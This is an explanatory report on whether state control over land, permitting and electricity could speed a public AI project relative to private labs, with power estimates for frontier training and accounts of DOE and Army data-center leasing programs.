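# State control over power, land and permitting as an advantage for a public AI project

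## How AI data centers get power, land and permits

An AI data center houses specialized chips that train and run AI models. It needs land, permission to build, and a large, steady supply of electricity, and public bodies own or regulate part of each. In the United States, a city or county decides what can be built on a plot, state agencies issue environmental permits, and state and federal regulators oversee the companies that deliver electricity. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns large sites and has emergency powers over electricity. The biggest campuses draw power on the scale of a gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 megawatts (MW), or about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

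Could a government that controls energy and siting use that control to give its own AI project a decisive lead over private labs? A public AI project is an effort to build the most capable AI systems, owned or directed by one government or several jointly. Its rivals would be the frontier labs, the private companies that train models at or near that level today.

### Proposals for a public project

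The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected a joint venture more than outright nationalization, with the labs and cloud companies merging more or less voluntarily into a national effort.

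Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) gave the idea official backing. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission, which Congress created in 2000, asked for authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for items in the AI supply chain to receive a "DX" rating, which marks an order as a national priority and puts it ahead of ordinary ones.

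In both versions, the leading labs join the project as partners or contractors. The state's control over energy would then speed up one combined effort, and denying energy would matter only against companies that stay out. A public project would compete fully with private labs only if the government built separately.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including data center builders and constitutional lawyers. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, left open whether the labs should be nationalized, put on contract or handled in some other way. They were firmer that a national project would need a new data center with security designed in from the start, and said the government might have to break ground on a gigawatt-scale site within months. But they also said that essential infrastructure has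 lead times of years. A government that wanted such a project would have to shorten those lead times, and the obvious way to try is to use its control over land, permits and power.

Public efforts are much smaller or have not started. The largest American one is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) presents as a scientific platform. Its director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that funding limits it (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry has committed $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar contributions. Because the project accepts donated access to private companies' models, it is, at least for now, a customer of the frontier labs and hardly competes with them.

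Seven European states led by France and the Netherlands launched a joint nonprofit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, on 2 December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the seven are studying whether to contribute 100 million hours of computing on graphics processors a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. They would reserve that time on public machines rather than build a new data center, so the laboratory provides little evidence about a state's power over siting. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that operations are due to start in the second quarter of 2027.

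The European Union's larger program is for AI "gigafactories", very large shared computing sites. It opened a call for seven of them in July 2026, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported. The sums are in the tens of billions of euros, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone, according to an open letter by 59 European founders and scientists summarized in IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). The signatories were lobbying for money, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

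As of December 2026, no public project is known to train models at frontier scale. A secret one is conceivable, but a gigawatt campus would be hard to hide because so many separate bodies have to agree to it.

### From a plot of land to first power

A developer that wants to build a 1 GW data center campus in the United States first needs local approval, because cities and counties decide through zoning whether a data center can be built on a site. Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication for the electricity industry, cites a National League of Cities count of at least 81 cities and counties with moratoria on data centers. A developer blocked in one county can try another, but it can't easily appeal to the federal government. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, said in June 2026 that siting and construction remain matters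 for the states.

State environmental permits come next, covering air emissions, water withdrawal and wastewater. The order in which approvals are processed can matter as much as the standards. Under an executive order that Governor Josh Shapiro signed in August 2026, Pennsylvania runs two tracks for data centers above 25 MW. Developers who accept the state's conditions on power supply, environment and costs get a rolling review, in which the state agency reviews each part of the application as it arrives. For everyone else, the agency won't start its review until the developer has all local permits and any water authorizations. If, for illustration, the local and water approvals take 12 months and the state review takes 9, the developer waits 12 months when they fully overlap and 21 when they run one after the other, even though the agency works at the same speed. Katie Blume of Conservation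 Voters of Pennsylvania, a campaign group, told Utility Dive that the order would weed out speculators who don't want to spend five years on permits, but that figure is her guess about the slower track, not a measured wait.

Meanwhile the developer asks for a grid study. Engineers at the utility or the grid operator, which runs a region's high-voltage network, work out whether the existing lines can carry another gigawatt and, if not, what needs to be built. The rules for these studies are changing. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or fix how they connect large loads, its term for very large electricity customers, and later gave them until mid-November to respond. ERCOT, the operator for most of Texas, was not among the six. It had begun a collective study of about 300 data centers of 75 MW or more, with results due on 9 April 2027. In August 2026 an ERCOT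 official told state regulators that the study would miss that date because Governor Greg Abbott had ordered an audit of the proposals first.

If the study comes out well, somebody has to pay for and build the substation, where transformers step the voltage down from the transmission line to the campus. A utility, often a privately owned monopoly, usually controls this step through its contracts with the customer. Utility Dive reported two disputes over such terms in August 2026. In Wisconsin, Microsoft complained to FERC that two affiliated companies, a transmission owner and a utility, had written the agreements for its campus without its input, and that it could end up paying twice for the same facilities. In Illinois, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused the utility ComEd of using monopoly power to kill its project, in a dispute over when a security deposit was due. If Microsoft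 can't dictate terms at this step, a public project with an ordinary customer's rights probably couldn't either. Neither the utility nor the city controls the manufacturers that supply the equipment. Harris and Harris add that the United States relies on Chinese factories for key data center components, which a project with high security needs might have to refuse.

The campus also needs someone to generate its power. States decide who may sell electricity to retail customers, and some now also regulate where that electricity comes from. Pennsylvania's faster track requires new generation from the same local zone of the grid, with a share of firm clean power that rises from 10% to 32% by 2035. Analysts at the bank Jefferies thought this would rule out new long-term deals between data centers and existing plants in the state, but that Amazon's earlier contract with the Susquehanna nuclear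 plant was safe.

The last step is energization, a separate decision in which the grid operator lets the customer switch on. A project can fail here after passing every other step. In August 2026 ERCOT had 17 large loads, mostly data centers, that had passed every other step and expected to come online that year. The governor's audit covered them too. Together they would reach about 6.6 GW, but only over some five years, so a project may get its first power years before its full supply. Even after approval, ERCOT can disconnect a data center that poses an imminent risk to the grid and keep it off until the owner shows that it complies, under rules the Texas utility commission adopted in July 2026. Industry groups dispute the commission's authority to do this.

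All of this makes it hard to give a single "usual wait" for a 1 GW campus. Two states rewrote their procedures in the same month, and developers had to adjust projects already under way. Fast approval at one step also saves little time if the next step is slow. For example, a president could hand over federal land in a week, but the project would still need to obtain a transformer.

### Energy, capacity and kinds of control

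Energy is the total electricity used over a period, and capacity is the rate at which the system can supply it at a given moment. A campus that runs at 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of energy. Whether the grid can accept the campus depends mostly on capacity, because the power plants and lines must be able to deliver that extra gigawatt on the hottest afternoon of the year, when other demand is also high.

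Firm service is supply that a customer can count on, while the grid operator may cut non-firm service when power is short. A government could try to deprive a rival private lab of power by reserving all the firm capacity in a region for its own project, leaving the lab with non-firm service. If the grid operator then cut the lab off completely for 2% of the hours in a year, the lab would lose 175 hours and 2% of its energy, which would hinder it but not defeat it. An executive at TeraWulf, which is building a 750 MW data center, told Utility Dive that anyone who wants grid power at scale already "cannot have 100% of the hours". Modelling by Boston University researchers suggests that AI workloads could give up between 18% and 55% of their average power and still meet their service requirements.

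Operators are less keen on curtailment than the modelling would suggest. Some fear that their hardware could be damaged if a utility can cut their power, and an official at Portland General Electric said that ordinary bill credits are too small to guarantee that data centers will cut lucrative work. Still, a lab that is refused firm capacity loses far less than one that is refused a connection.

The government's advantage also depends on whether it acts as an owner, a regulator or a buyer. As an owner, it can choose who uses its property, within the laws on public property. If DOE owns a suitable site, it can offer that site to a public project without first persuading a seller. As a regulator, the government sets terms for other people's property and has to defend them. FERC, for instance, must consider whether a grid operator's terms are "just and reasonable", and wanting one customer to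 win does not obviously justify terms that favor it. As a buyer, the government pays the price and waits its turn, as Amazon does. A priority rating of the kind the commission proposed would change this by letting the government buy from private suppliers and still be served first.

### Speeding up one project, slowing down the others

If the public project would have its electricity in January 2029 and the nearest private lab would have the same amount in July 2029, the public project has a six-month lead. The government can widen that lead by getting electricity to the public project sooner or to the private lab later. These require different legal powers, but people who talk about the state's "control of energy" tend not to distinguish between them.

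A government can speed up its own project by finding perhaps one good site and getting one campus through the steps above, but to slow the other labs down it would have to act everywhere they might build. Goldman Sachs expects power demand from all US data centers to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, according to Utility Dive. A 1 GW public project would be about 1.5% of the 2027 total, so it would barely affect the labs unless it used up the spare capacity at a substation where one of them was waiting for power.

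Delay at the permit stage also works only on campuses that do not exist yet. The Texas pause held up new connections but did not affect data centers already on the grid. It would have held up a new public campus too, unless it included an exemption. Pennsylvania's two-track system comes closer to a tool for favoring chosen projects, since one order speeds up some applicants and slows down others. But the state sorts applicants by whether they accept its conditions, so a private lab can get the faster track by agreeing to them.

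No single government in the United States controls both energy and siting. The Trump administration has pressed utilities to help the country win an AI race with China, while governors and dozens of local councils have been putting up barriers to data centers. In October 2025 DOE directed FERC to set rules for connecting data centers. Eight months later FERC let each region write its own rules and left retail service to the states. About a third of Americans live outside those regions. The White House and Congress also disagree over funding. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, which would serve the closest thing the country has to a public AI project, and FedScoop reports that both chambers of Congress turned it down.

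## How much electricity a frontier AI project needs

The power a public AI project would need depends mostly on the size of the model it would train. Matching the largest private campus takes a little over a gigawatt today. The largest version of a US national project would take about 14 to 23 GW, roughly two to three times the best-known estimate for it.

### From a training run to gigawatts

Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. The conversion to power starts with the number of chips:

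chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds of training)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak computing speed that it achieves over the training run. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. An Nvidia H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that speeds up training. The research institute Epoch AI uses that figure in *Largest AI Data Center* to convert other chips into H100-equivalents.

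Suppose a project wants to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP, so this run would be about 50 times larger. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one H100 performs about 6.8 × 10²¹ operations at that utilization, so the project needs about 731,000 of them.

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1,275 watts per chip including the server's processors, memory and fans. At that rate, the servers need 932 MW. Switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14%, according to Epoch AI's figures, which brings the campus's IT power (the power for all its computing hardware) to 1,063 MW.

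Cooling and electrical losses add to the power the IT equipment draws. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by its IT power. At a PUE of 1.2 the campus needs 1.28 GW, and at 1.4 it needs 1.49 GW. For a grid connection, the PUE at peak matters more than the yearly average.

A project short of power can train for longer. Training for 200 days instead of 100 halves the chips and power it needs, but uses about the same total energy and gives a rival an extra 100 days to finish first. The project can also buy newer chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chips become roughly 40% more energy efficient each year, so chips two years newer do the same work with about half the power. Data on whole sites support that rate. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months and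 the record for power every ten, which implies that computing per watt at the record sites has risen by about 43% a year.

### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by Epoch AI in July 2025, gives the estimate that people usually cite for a US national project. It assumes that the government would pool most of the country's AI chips and spend about the same share of national income as the Apollo program did at its peak, or $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales to get 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. At 40% utilization for 100 days, those chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the paper's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ and about 500 times the largest run known at the time.

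Berg and Ho put the power requirement at 7.4 GW. Developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in the United States in 2027, so they concluded that power would not be a bottleneck compared with chips "for a while".

The 7.4 GW estimate is too low. If all 27 million chips were H100s in standard servers, they would need 37.9 GW at the PUE of 1.1 that Berg and Ho chose. Berg and Ho reasonably reduced this because newer chips are more efficient, but they also list the 40% utilization among the inputs to the power figure. Utilization belongs in the FLOP calculation, where it accounts for the time chips spend waiting, but waiting chips still draw a lot of power. Without this factor, the requirement is 7.4 ÷ 0.4, or 18.5 GW.

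*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) compares power readings from nine training runs on H100 servers. A model the size of GPT-3, trained on 64 servers, drew an average of 7.67 kW per server, or 75% of the rated power. The lowest-power run, an image classifier whose small batches left the GPUs at 36% utilization, drew 4.6 kW, or 45%. An idle server drew 1.8 kW. A server training a language model at 40% of its peak arithmetic rate therefore probably draws around three-quarters of its rated power. These were short runs on one generation of chip, and a months-long run with breakdowns might average somewhat less.

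The rating slightly overstates what the grid must supply. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports a maximum of about 8.4 kW with the GPUs near full use, and the highest reading in the later comparison was 8.76 kW, or 86% of the rating. But Berg and Ho left out the equipment between servers and used a PUE of 1.1, below the peak values of 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch AI now uses for individual sites, both of which lower their estimate.

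| Assumption for 27 million H100-equivalents | Power needed |
|---|---|
| As published by Berg and Ho, with the 40% factor | 7.4 GW |
| Servers at 75% of rating, the average in the GPT-3-size run | 13.9 GW |
| Servers at 86% of rating, the highest reading | 15.9 GW |
| Servers at full rated power | 18.5 GW |
| Full rated power, plus 14% for other IT equipment and a PUE of 1.2 | 23.0 GW |

The published figure implies about 250 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, which is low compared with real sites. Epoch AI's data put Colossus 2, the Tennessee site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at around 860 watts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at around 820. Meta's Hyperion, due in 2028 with newer chips, would need about 440. Even at Hyperion's efficiency, 27 million H100-equivalents would take 12 GW before cooling.

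The comparison with gas plants therefore fails. The 8.8 GW of gas capacity planned for 2027 would cover between 38% and 63% of the corrected requirement, and Berg and Ho expected much of it to go to data centers anyway. A national project that took those plants would speed itself up, but it would also take power from private developers.

Berg and Ho also suggested enlarging the project at Abilene, Texas, or the one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, with power requisitioned from nearby plants. They estimated that this would take about 2% of generating capacity in Texas or 6% in Pennsylvania, and thought that local people would barely notice. At 18.5 GW the shares rise to about 10% and 29%, and people in Pennsylvania would notice a loss that large. The generating equipment would still cost little compared with the chips. Berg and Ho priced it at about $8 billion, and two and a half times that is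 about $20 billion, against the $230 billion a year they expected the chips to cost. Getting so much generation and transmission to one place by the end of 2027 would be harder. The largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, and the densest cluster of plants that Berg and Ho cite as a precedent totals about 10 GW.

Power might still not be the bottleneck for a project that left the chips where they were. Companies would have bought most of the 27 million chips for their own data centers and already found electricity for them. Berg and Ho chose a single site because it was the worst case for power, and the correction weakens their argument most in that case. However, linking many sites for one training run creates technical problems.

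### The largest sites today

A public project can compete without pooling all the country's chips, because each of its rivals has far fewer. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first with about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. This order is uncertain because Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, even though it has less power than New Carlisle.

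New Carlisle would need about 1.24 GW from its suppliers, including power for cooling, at a PUE of 1.2. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. A public project that opened in 2028 would need roughly 2.7 GW to match Fairwater.

Growth should continue after that, though forecasts for single training runs are extrapolations. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed for a frontier run has doubled about every year and could reach 10 GW by the end of the decade. Epoch AI had earlier extrapolated from its supercomputer data that the largest supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 GW.

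Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecast steeper growth. It put the largest training cluster at about a million H100-equivalents and 1 GW around 2026, 10 million and 10 GW around 2028, and 100 million and 100 GW around 2030. The 2026 forecast was almost exactly right. The 2028 power forecast now looks about four times too high for any single campus, since the largest one planned has 2.3 GW of IT power. Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 10 million forecast. For 2030, the trend points to about 10 GW, and the forecast of 100 GW is now closer to what is expected for all US AI data centers together.

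### The largest run and the rest of the lab

All these figures describe the biggest training run or the site that could host it, but a frontier lab also runs experiments to find out what to train and serves finished models to users. Ostrovsky cites estimates that final training runs take less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

A project with a 1.28 GW run doesn't necessarily need another 4 GW for experiments, because a 100-day run occupies its campus for 27% of the year and researchers can use the same chips for the other 265 days. But a project with only one campus would have to stop most of its experiments during the big run, while a rival with a second campus could continue them. Berg and Ho's 2 × 10²⁹ run is an extreme case, since it would tie up all 27 million chips for 100 days. They acknowledge that scaling up a thousandfold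 requires smaller test runs along the way, which take time.

Serving users takes more power than training does. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training accounted for about 35% of the power drawn by AI servers in 2024 and will fall to roughly 20% by 2030. It also assumes that servers answering users will run at only about 20% of their computing capability in 2030, because companies have to install enough servers for the busiest hours. Both assumptions come from industry contacts and analysts, with little measurement behind them.

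A public project with few outside users could need much less power than a private lab. If the lab has 5 GW and uses 1 GW for research, the public project could match its research effort with 1 GW. But the public project would give up the revenue that pays for the other 4 GW, and the lab could move some servers from serving users to research if the race became close.

### Total demand and forecasts to 2030

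Estimates of AI's worldwide power use differ several times over, mainly because some measure capacity and others consumption. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power at once, including cooling and other equipment. That is close to New York State's peak demand. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported an Epoch AI figure of over 10 GW. The two figures are consistent if the lower one covers only the chips, since 30 GW divided by Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.5 is 12 GW. At the low end, Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, projected that generative AI would actually draw 5 GW of IT power by the end of 2025.

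The United States has about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's supercomputer data, which would be some 22 GW of the 30 GW capacity. Gartner, a market research firm, expects dedicated AI data centers in the country to consume about 68 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. That is an average of 7.8 GW, but it leaves out AI servers in other data centers. A government deciding how much grid capacity to reserve needs the capacity figure rather than the average.

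Anthropic forecast in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. Anthropic was arguing for faster permits and more power plants, so it had an interest in a high number. Ostrovsky extrapolates to 100 GW for US AI data centers by 2030. RAND forecasts up to 327 GW worldwide in 2030 if chip supply and training demand keep growing exponentially, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

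Smith and colleagues use equipment shipments to forecast electricity use by all US data centers. They expect it to rise from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. AI servers account for 55% of the 2030 figure, not counting the electricity used for cooling. The International Energy Agency, using a similar method in early 2025, expected about 430 TWh. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about the number of chips, and shipment forecasts have changed a lot from one edition to the next.

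Consuming 649 TWh in a year means drawing an average of 74 GW. Data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they reserve, so Smith and colleagues convert that average into 148 GW of grid connections, which would require adding 17.4 GW a year nationwide from 2024 to 2030. A 2.7 GW public campus would take about two months' worth of those additions, and Berg and Ho's 18.5 GW national project would take slightly more than a year's worth.

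## Providing a site with public land, faster permits and host-state offers

A public project would need 2.7 GW of power to match Microsoft's largest planned campus, and it needs a site before it can draw that power. A national government can offer land it already owns and shorten its own reviews. Governments working together can invite countries to compete to host the project. The United States has offered federal land for AI since 2025, which provides some evidence about the national approach, although the developers it has chosen so far are all private companies.

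### What federal land changes

A government that builds on its own land usually doesn't need a rezoning vote. Local zoning generally can't stop a federal project on federal property, which is an advantage when dozens of cities and counties have data center moratoria. A private tenant on the same land has less protection. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let a state require an environmental permit from a private company mining in a national forest. Federal land could therefore help a government-owned campus more than it helps the private developers now getting it.

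The saving on the price of land is trivial. The former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, covers 3,556 acres. At an illustrative $20,000 an acre, the whole site would cost $71 million, or less than 0.1% of the $100 billion that developers plan to spend there.

The infrastructure and site work left by previous users are worth more. According to POWER Magazine's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*, Paducah already has heavy transmission capacity, a water treatment plant, fiber connections and roads. At the Idaho National Laboratory, according to solicitation documents quoted in Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 18 No. 34*, the land on offer includes an area already surveyed for a group of small reactors, which the developer NuScale cancelled in 2023. Many DOE sites also have guards, controlled perimeters and staff with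 security clearances. Harris and Harris wanted a national project to have security designed in from the start, which would be easier on such a site than in a business park.

But an existing power line only helps if the tenant may connect to it. In Idaho, DOE would not provide access to its internal electricity network, its federal water rights or a fiber connection, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. Developers would have to bring in a utility or build their own isolated power system, and buy water rights on the open market. DOE could presumably offer its own project more, but its internal network was built for a laboratory, and a gigawatt campus would still need new supply.

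Owning the land doesn't give the federal government a turbine or a power plant. A gas plant on federal land still needs an air permit, usually from a state agency, because the Clean Air Act requires even federal facilities to follow state air rules. Kentucky's utility regulator also has to approve the agreement for local cooperatives to supply power to the Paducah campus.

### How DOE chose its sites and developers

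In April 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) named 16 of its sites as candidates for AI data centers. Under the original timetable, reported by MeriTalk, a government technology publication, construction could begin by late 2025, with completion targeted for the end of 2027. In July, DOE chose four sites to go first. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) lists them as the Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, Paducah, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the program a step toward "the next Manhattan Project", but the same announcement said that DOE would invite private partners to do the building.

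The solicitations followed between September and November and offered very different amounts of land. DOE identified about 44,000 acres in Idaho, and told developers at an industry day that about 100,000 were available. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) lists ten tracts at Savannah River, totaling 3,103 acres. Oak Ridge offered two parcels, of 95 and 150 acres, and more than half of the larger one lies in a national historical park.

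The financial terms were much the same everywhere. The Department of Energy opened the Idaho competition with *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), which offered long-term leases "solely funded by the applicants". The applicants would build, operate and eventually decommission everything, and secure their own grid connections.

In March 2026 DOE announced its first large selection, a partnership at the former Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio, which had been on the list of 16 but was not one of the four sites. The Associated Press's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) describes a 10 GW data center with up to 10 GW of new generation, 9.2 GW of it from gas. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, would build the power plants and lines with the utility AEP Ohio. The plan includes $4.2 billion for grid upgrades and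 $33.3 billion of Japanese funding tied to the gas generation.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, is the landlord at Savannah River. On 20 July 2026, NNSA (2026) picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center. NNSA stressed that the selection was not a final award. The project would include about 2 GW of on-site generation, using gas at first and nuclear later. Amentum's partner for the digital infrastructure is the data center company DC BLOX.

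Paducah followed nine days later. The investment firm Brookfield would lease the land and run a 1.8 GW campus, and the energy company NextEra would own the power equipment. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) lists 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. POWER Magazine's figure of 4.6 GW of dedicated generation includes the batteries, which only store electricity. The gas plants would exceed the campus's full demand by 0.2 GW, so if a large unit broke down, the campus would have to use the batteries, draw on the grid or cut its load. POWER Magazine puts the computing load at a little over 1.2 GW, which would make Paducah slightly larger than New Carlisle, the biggest site operating today.

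| DOE site | Developer chosen | Planned campus | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SoftBank | 10 GW | DOE still working on the lease in August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Final documents unsigned in July |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease negotiations from July |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | DOE turned down the proposals for now |
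| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | Unknown | Up to 44,000 acres or more on offer |

The Oak Ridge decision became public in August. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that DOE had received proposals but wanted to concentrate on signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. A spokesman did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. Local opposition was growing, and both surrounding counties had two-year moratoria, though these don't apply inside the city of Oak Ridge. DOE didn't give opposition as a reason for its decision.

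A future public project could not simply take back the Oak Ridge land that has already gone to other users. The Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026) reports that the department has transferred more than 2,500 acres there to the community, and that companies on that land, many of them in the nuclear industry, have announced about $10 billion of investment.

DOE expected to announce its selections for Idaho on 19 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *DOE opportunity to lease INL land for AI data centers*. In 2026, DOE announced developers for three other sites but apparently none for Idaho.

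DOE now expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, four years after the program's original target, and the developers expect the full campus in 2032. DOE took almost nine months after issuing the Paducah solicitation to choose a developer. A public project that DOE ran itself could skip that competition, but it would still take years to build.

### Military land

The Army runs a parallel program under a law that lets the armed services lease out property they don't currently need. In March 2026 it chose two firms for exclusive negotiations, according to its announcement, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The Army expected the first part of Fort Bliss to operate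 in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and Dugway to follow in fiscal year 2029. If Fort Bliss meets that date, it will be years ahead of Paducah, though that first part may be a small fraction of the campus.

In November the Army offered land at nine more bases. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reported that the leases would run for 25 years and that bids were due by 18 January 2027. The Army will consider a power plant with or without a data center, but will reject any bid for a data center alone. It wants the leased site to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and maintain it for at least 14 days.

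In the spring, TechRadar's *US Army will host commercial data centers on 'underutilized' base land* described two of the nine bases, Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, as close to confirmation. Both are now seeking proposals, which suggests that owning a large base and wanting a data center on it are not enough to get one quickly.

### Whether any of it is reserved for a public project

The federal land program mostly speeds up private developers, and some of the benefit may go to a frontier lab. SoftBank is a partner of OpenAI and Oracle in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, and the companies had said that one Stargate site would be in the Midwest. Portsmouth is an obvious candidate, though this doesn't prove that it will serve OpenAI. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reported that Brookfield was still discussing the Paducah space with commercial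 partners. Apparently no rule would stop a lab from renting there.

None of the DOE announcements for Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River reserves a specific amount of computing for the Genesis Mission. Portsmouth comes closest, because DOE said the project would support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security, but it didn't say how much computing researchers would get. For the Idaho site, Mondaq noted that applicants "may discuss" providing computing resources to DOE, which left the matter to negotiation.

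Oak Ridge would have been the natural place for a public share because one of its parcels is next to a national laboratory with some of the world's fastest computers. In the Department of Energy (DOE)'s *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), Darío Gil, who also directs the Genesis Mission, said the offer was "more than a ground lease" because companies could work with the national laboratories, but DOE then set the proposals aside.

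The Army is asking for more and would receive access to computing power in return for its land, according to TechRadar. Such clauses could supply a public project if the government asked for enough. If DOE took 10% of Paducah's computing as rent, it would have about 120 MW, roughly a seventh of what OpenAI already has at Abilene. That would be valuable for research but far too little to get ahead of a frontier lab.

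The Genesis Mission has computers built for it. In October 2025 DOE announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that Nvidia and Oracle would build for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. At roughly 2 kW per chip, it would need about 0.2 GW, which is very large for a scientific computer but only about a fifth of the power of the largest private site.

DOE could still keep some land for itself. The Idaho tracts are large enough for many campuses, and most of the 16 original sites have no announced developer. DOE is also planning national nuclear campuses, which may include data centers. Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026) reported on 2 December that three states would begin drafting host agreements. But each lease removes a site for decades, and DOE is leasing the sites with the best power lines first. If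 the government decides in 2028 that it wants its own campus, its best land may already be leased.

Refusing federal land to private labs would do little to slow them, because the largest campuses operating today, at New Carlisle, Memphis and Abilene, are all outside the federal program.

### The July 2025 permitting order

On 23 July 2025, the day before DOE named its four sites, President Trump signed the order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI, along with the power plants, lines and equipment that serve them. A project qualifies for special treatment if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 MW of load, or it protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can designate other projects. A gigawatt public campus would easily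 meet any of these criteria, but so would every campus a frontier lab is likely to build.

The order replaced a January 2025 order by President Biden, which had also offered federal sites for AI but required developers to bring clean power. RCR Wireless' *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects* notes that the new order removed the clean energy rules. As a result, nearly all the generation planned at Portsmouth and Paducah is gas. The conditions on federal land thus changed within six months, and a project that takes five years to build will run into at least one new presidential term.

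Most of the promised speed comes from changes to environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study the environmental effects of their major actions. The most detailed study, an environmental impact statement, has had a two-year deadline since 2023, though agencies can extend it. An agency can skip both this statement and a shorter assessment if the action falls under a categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions that normally have no significant effect. The order directs agencies to find existing exclusions that fit data centers and to create new ones. Hogan Lovells reported that DOE intended to apply exclusions liberally to the projects it selected.

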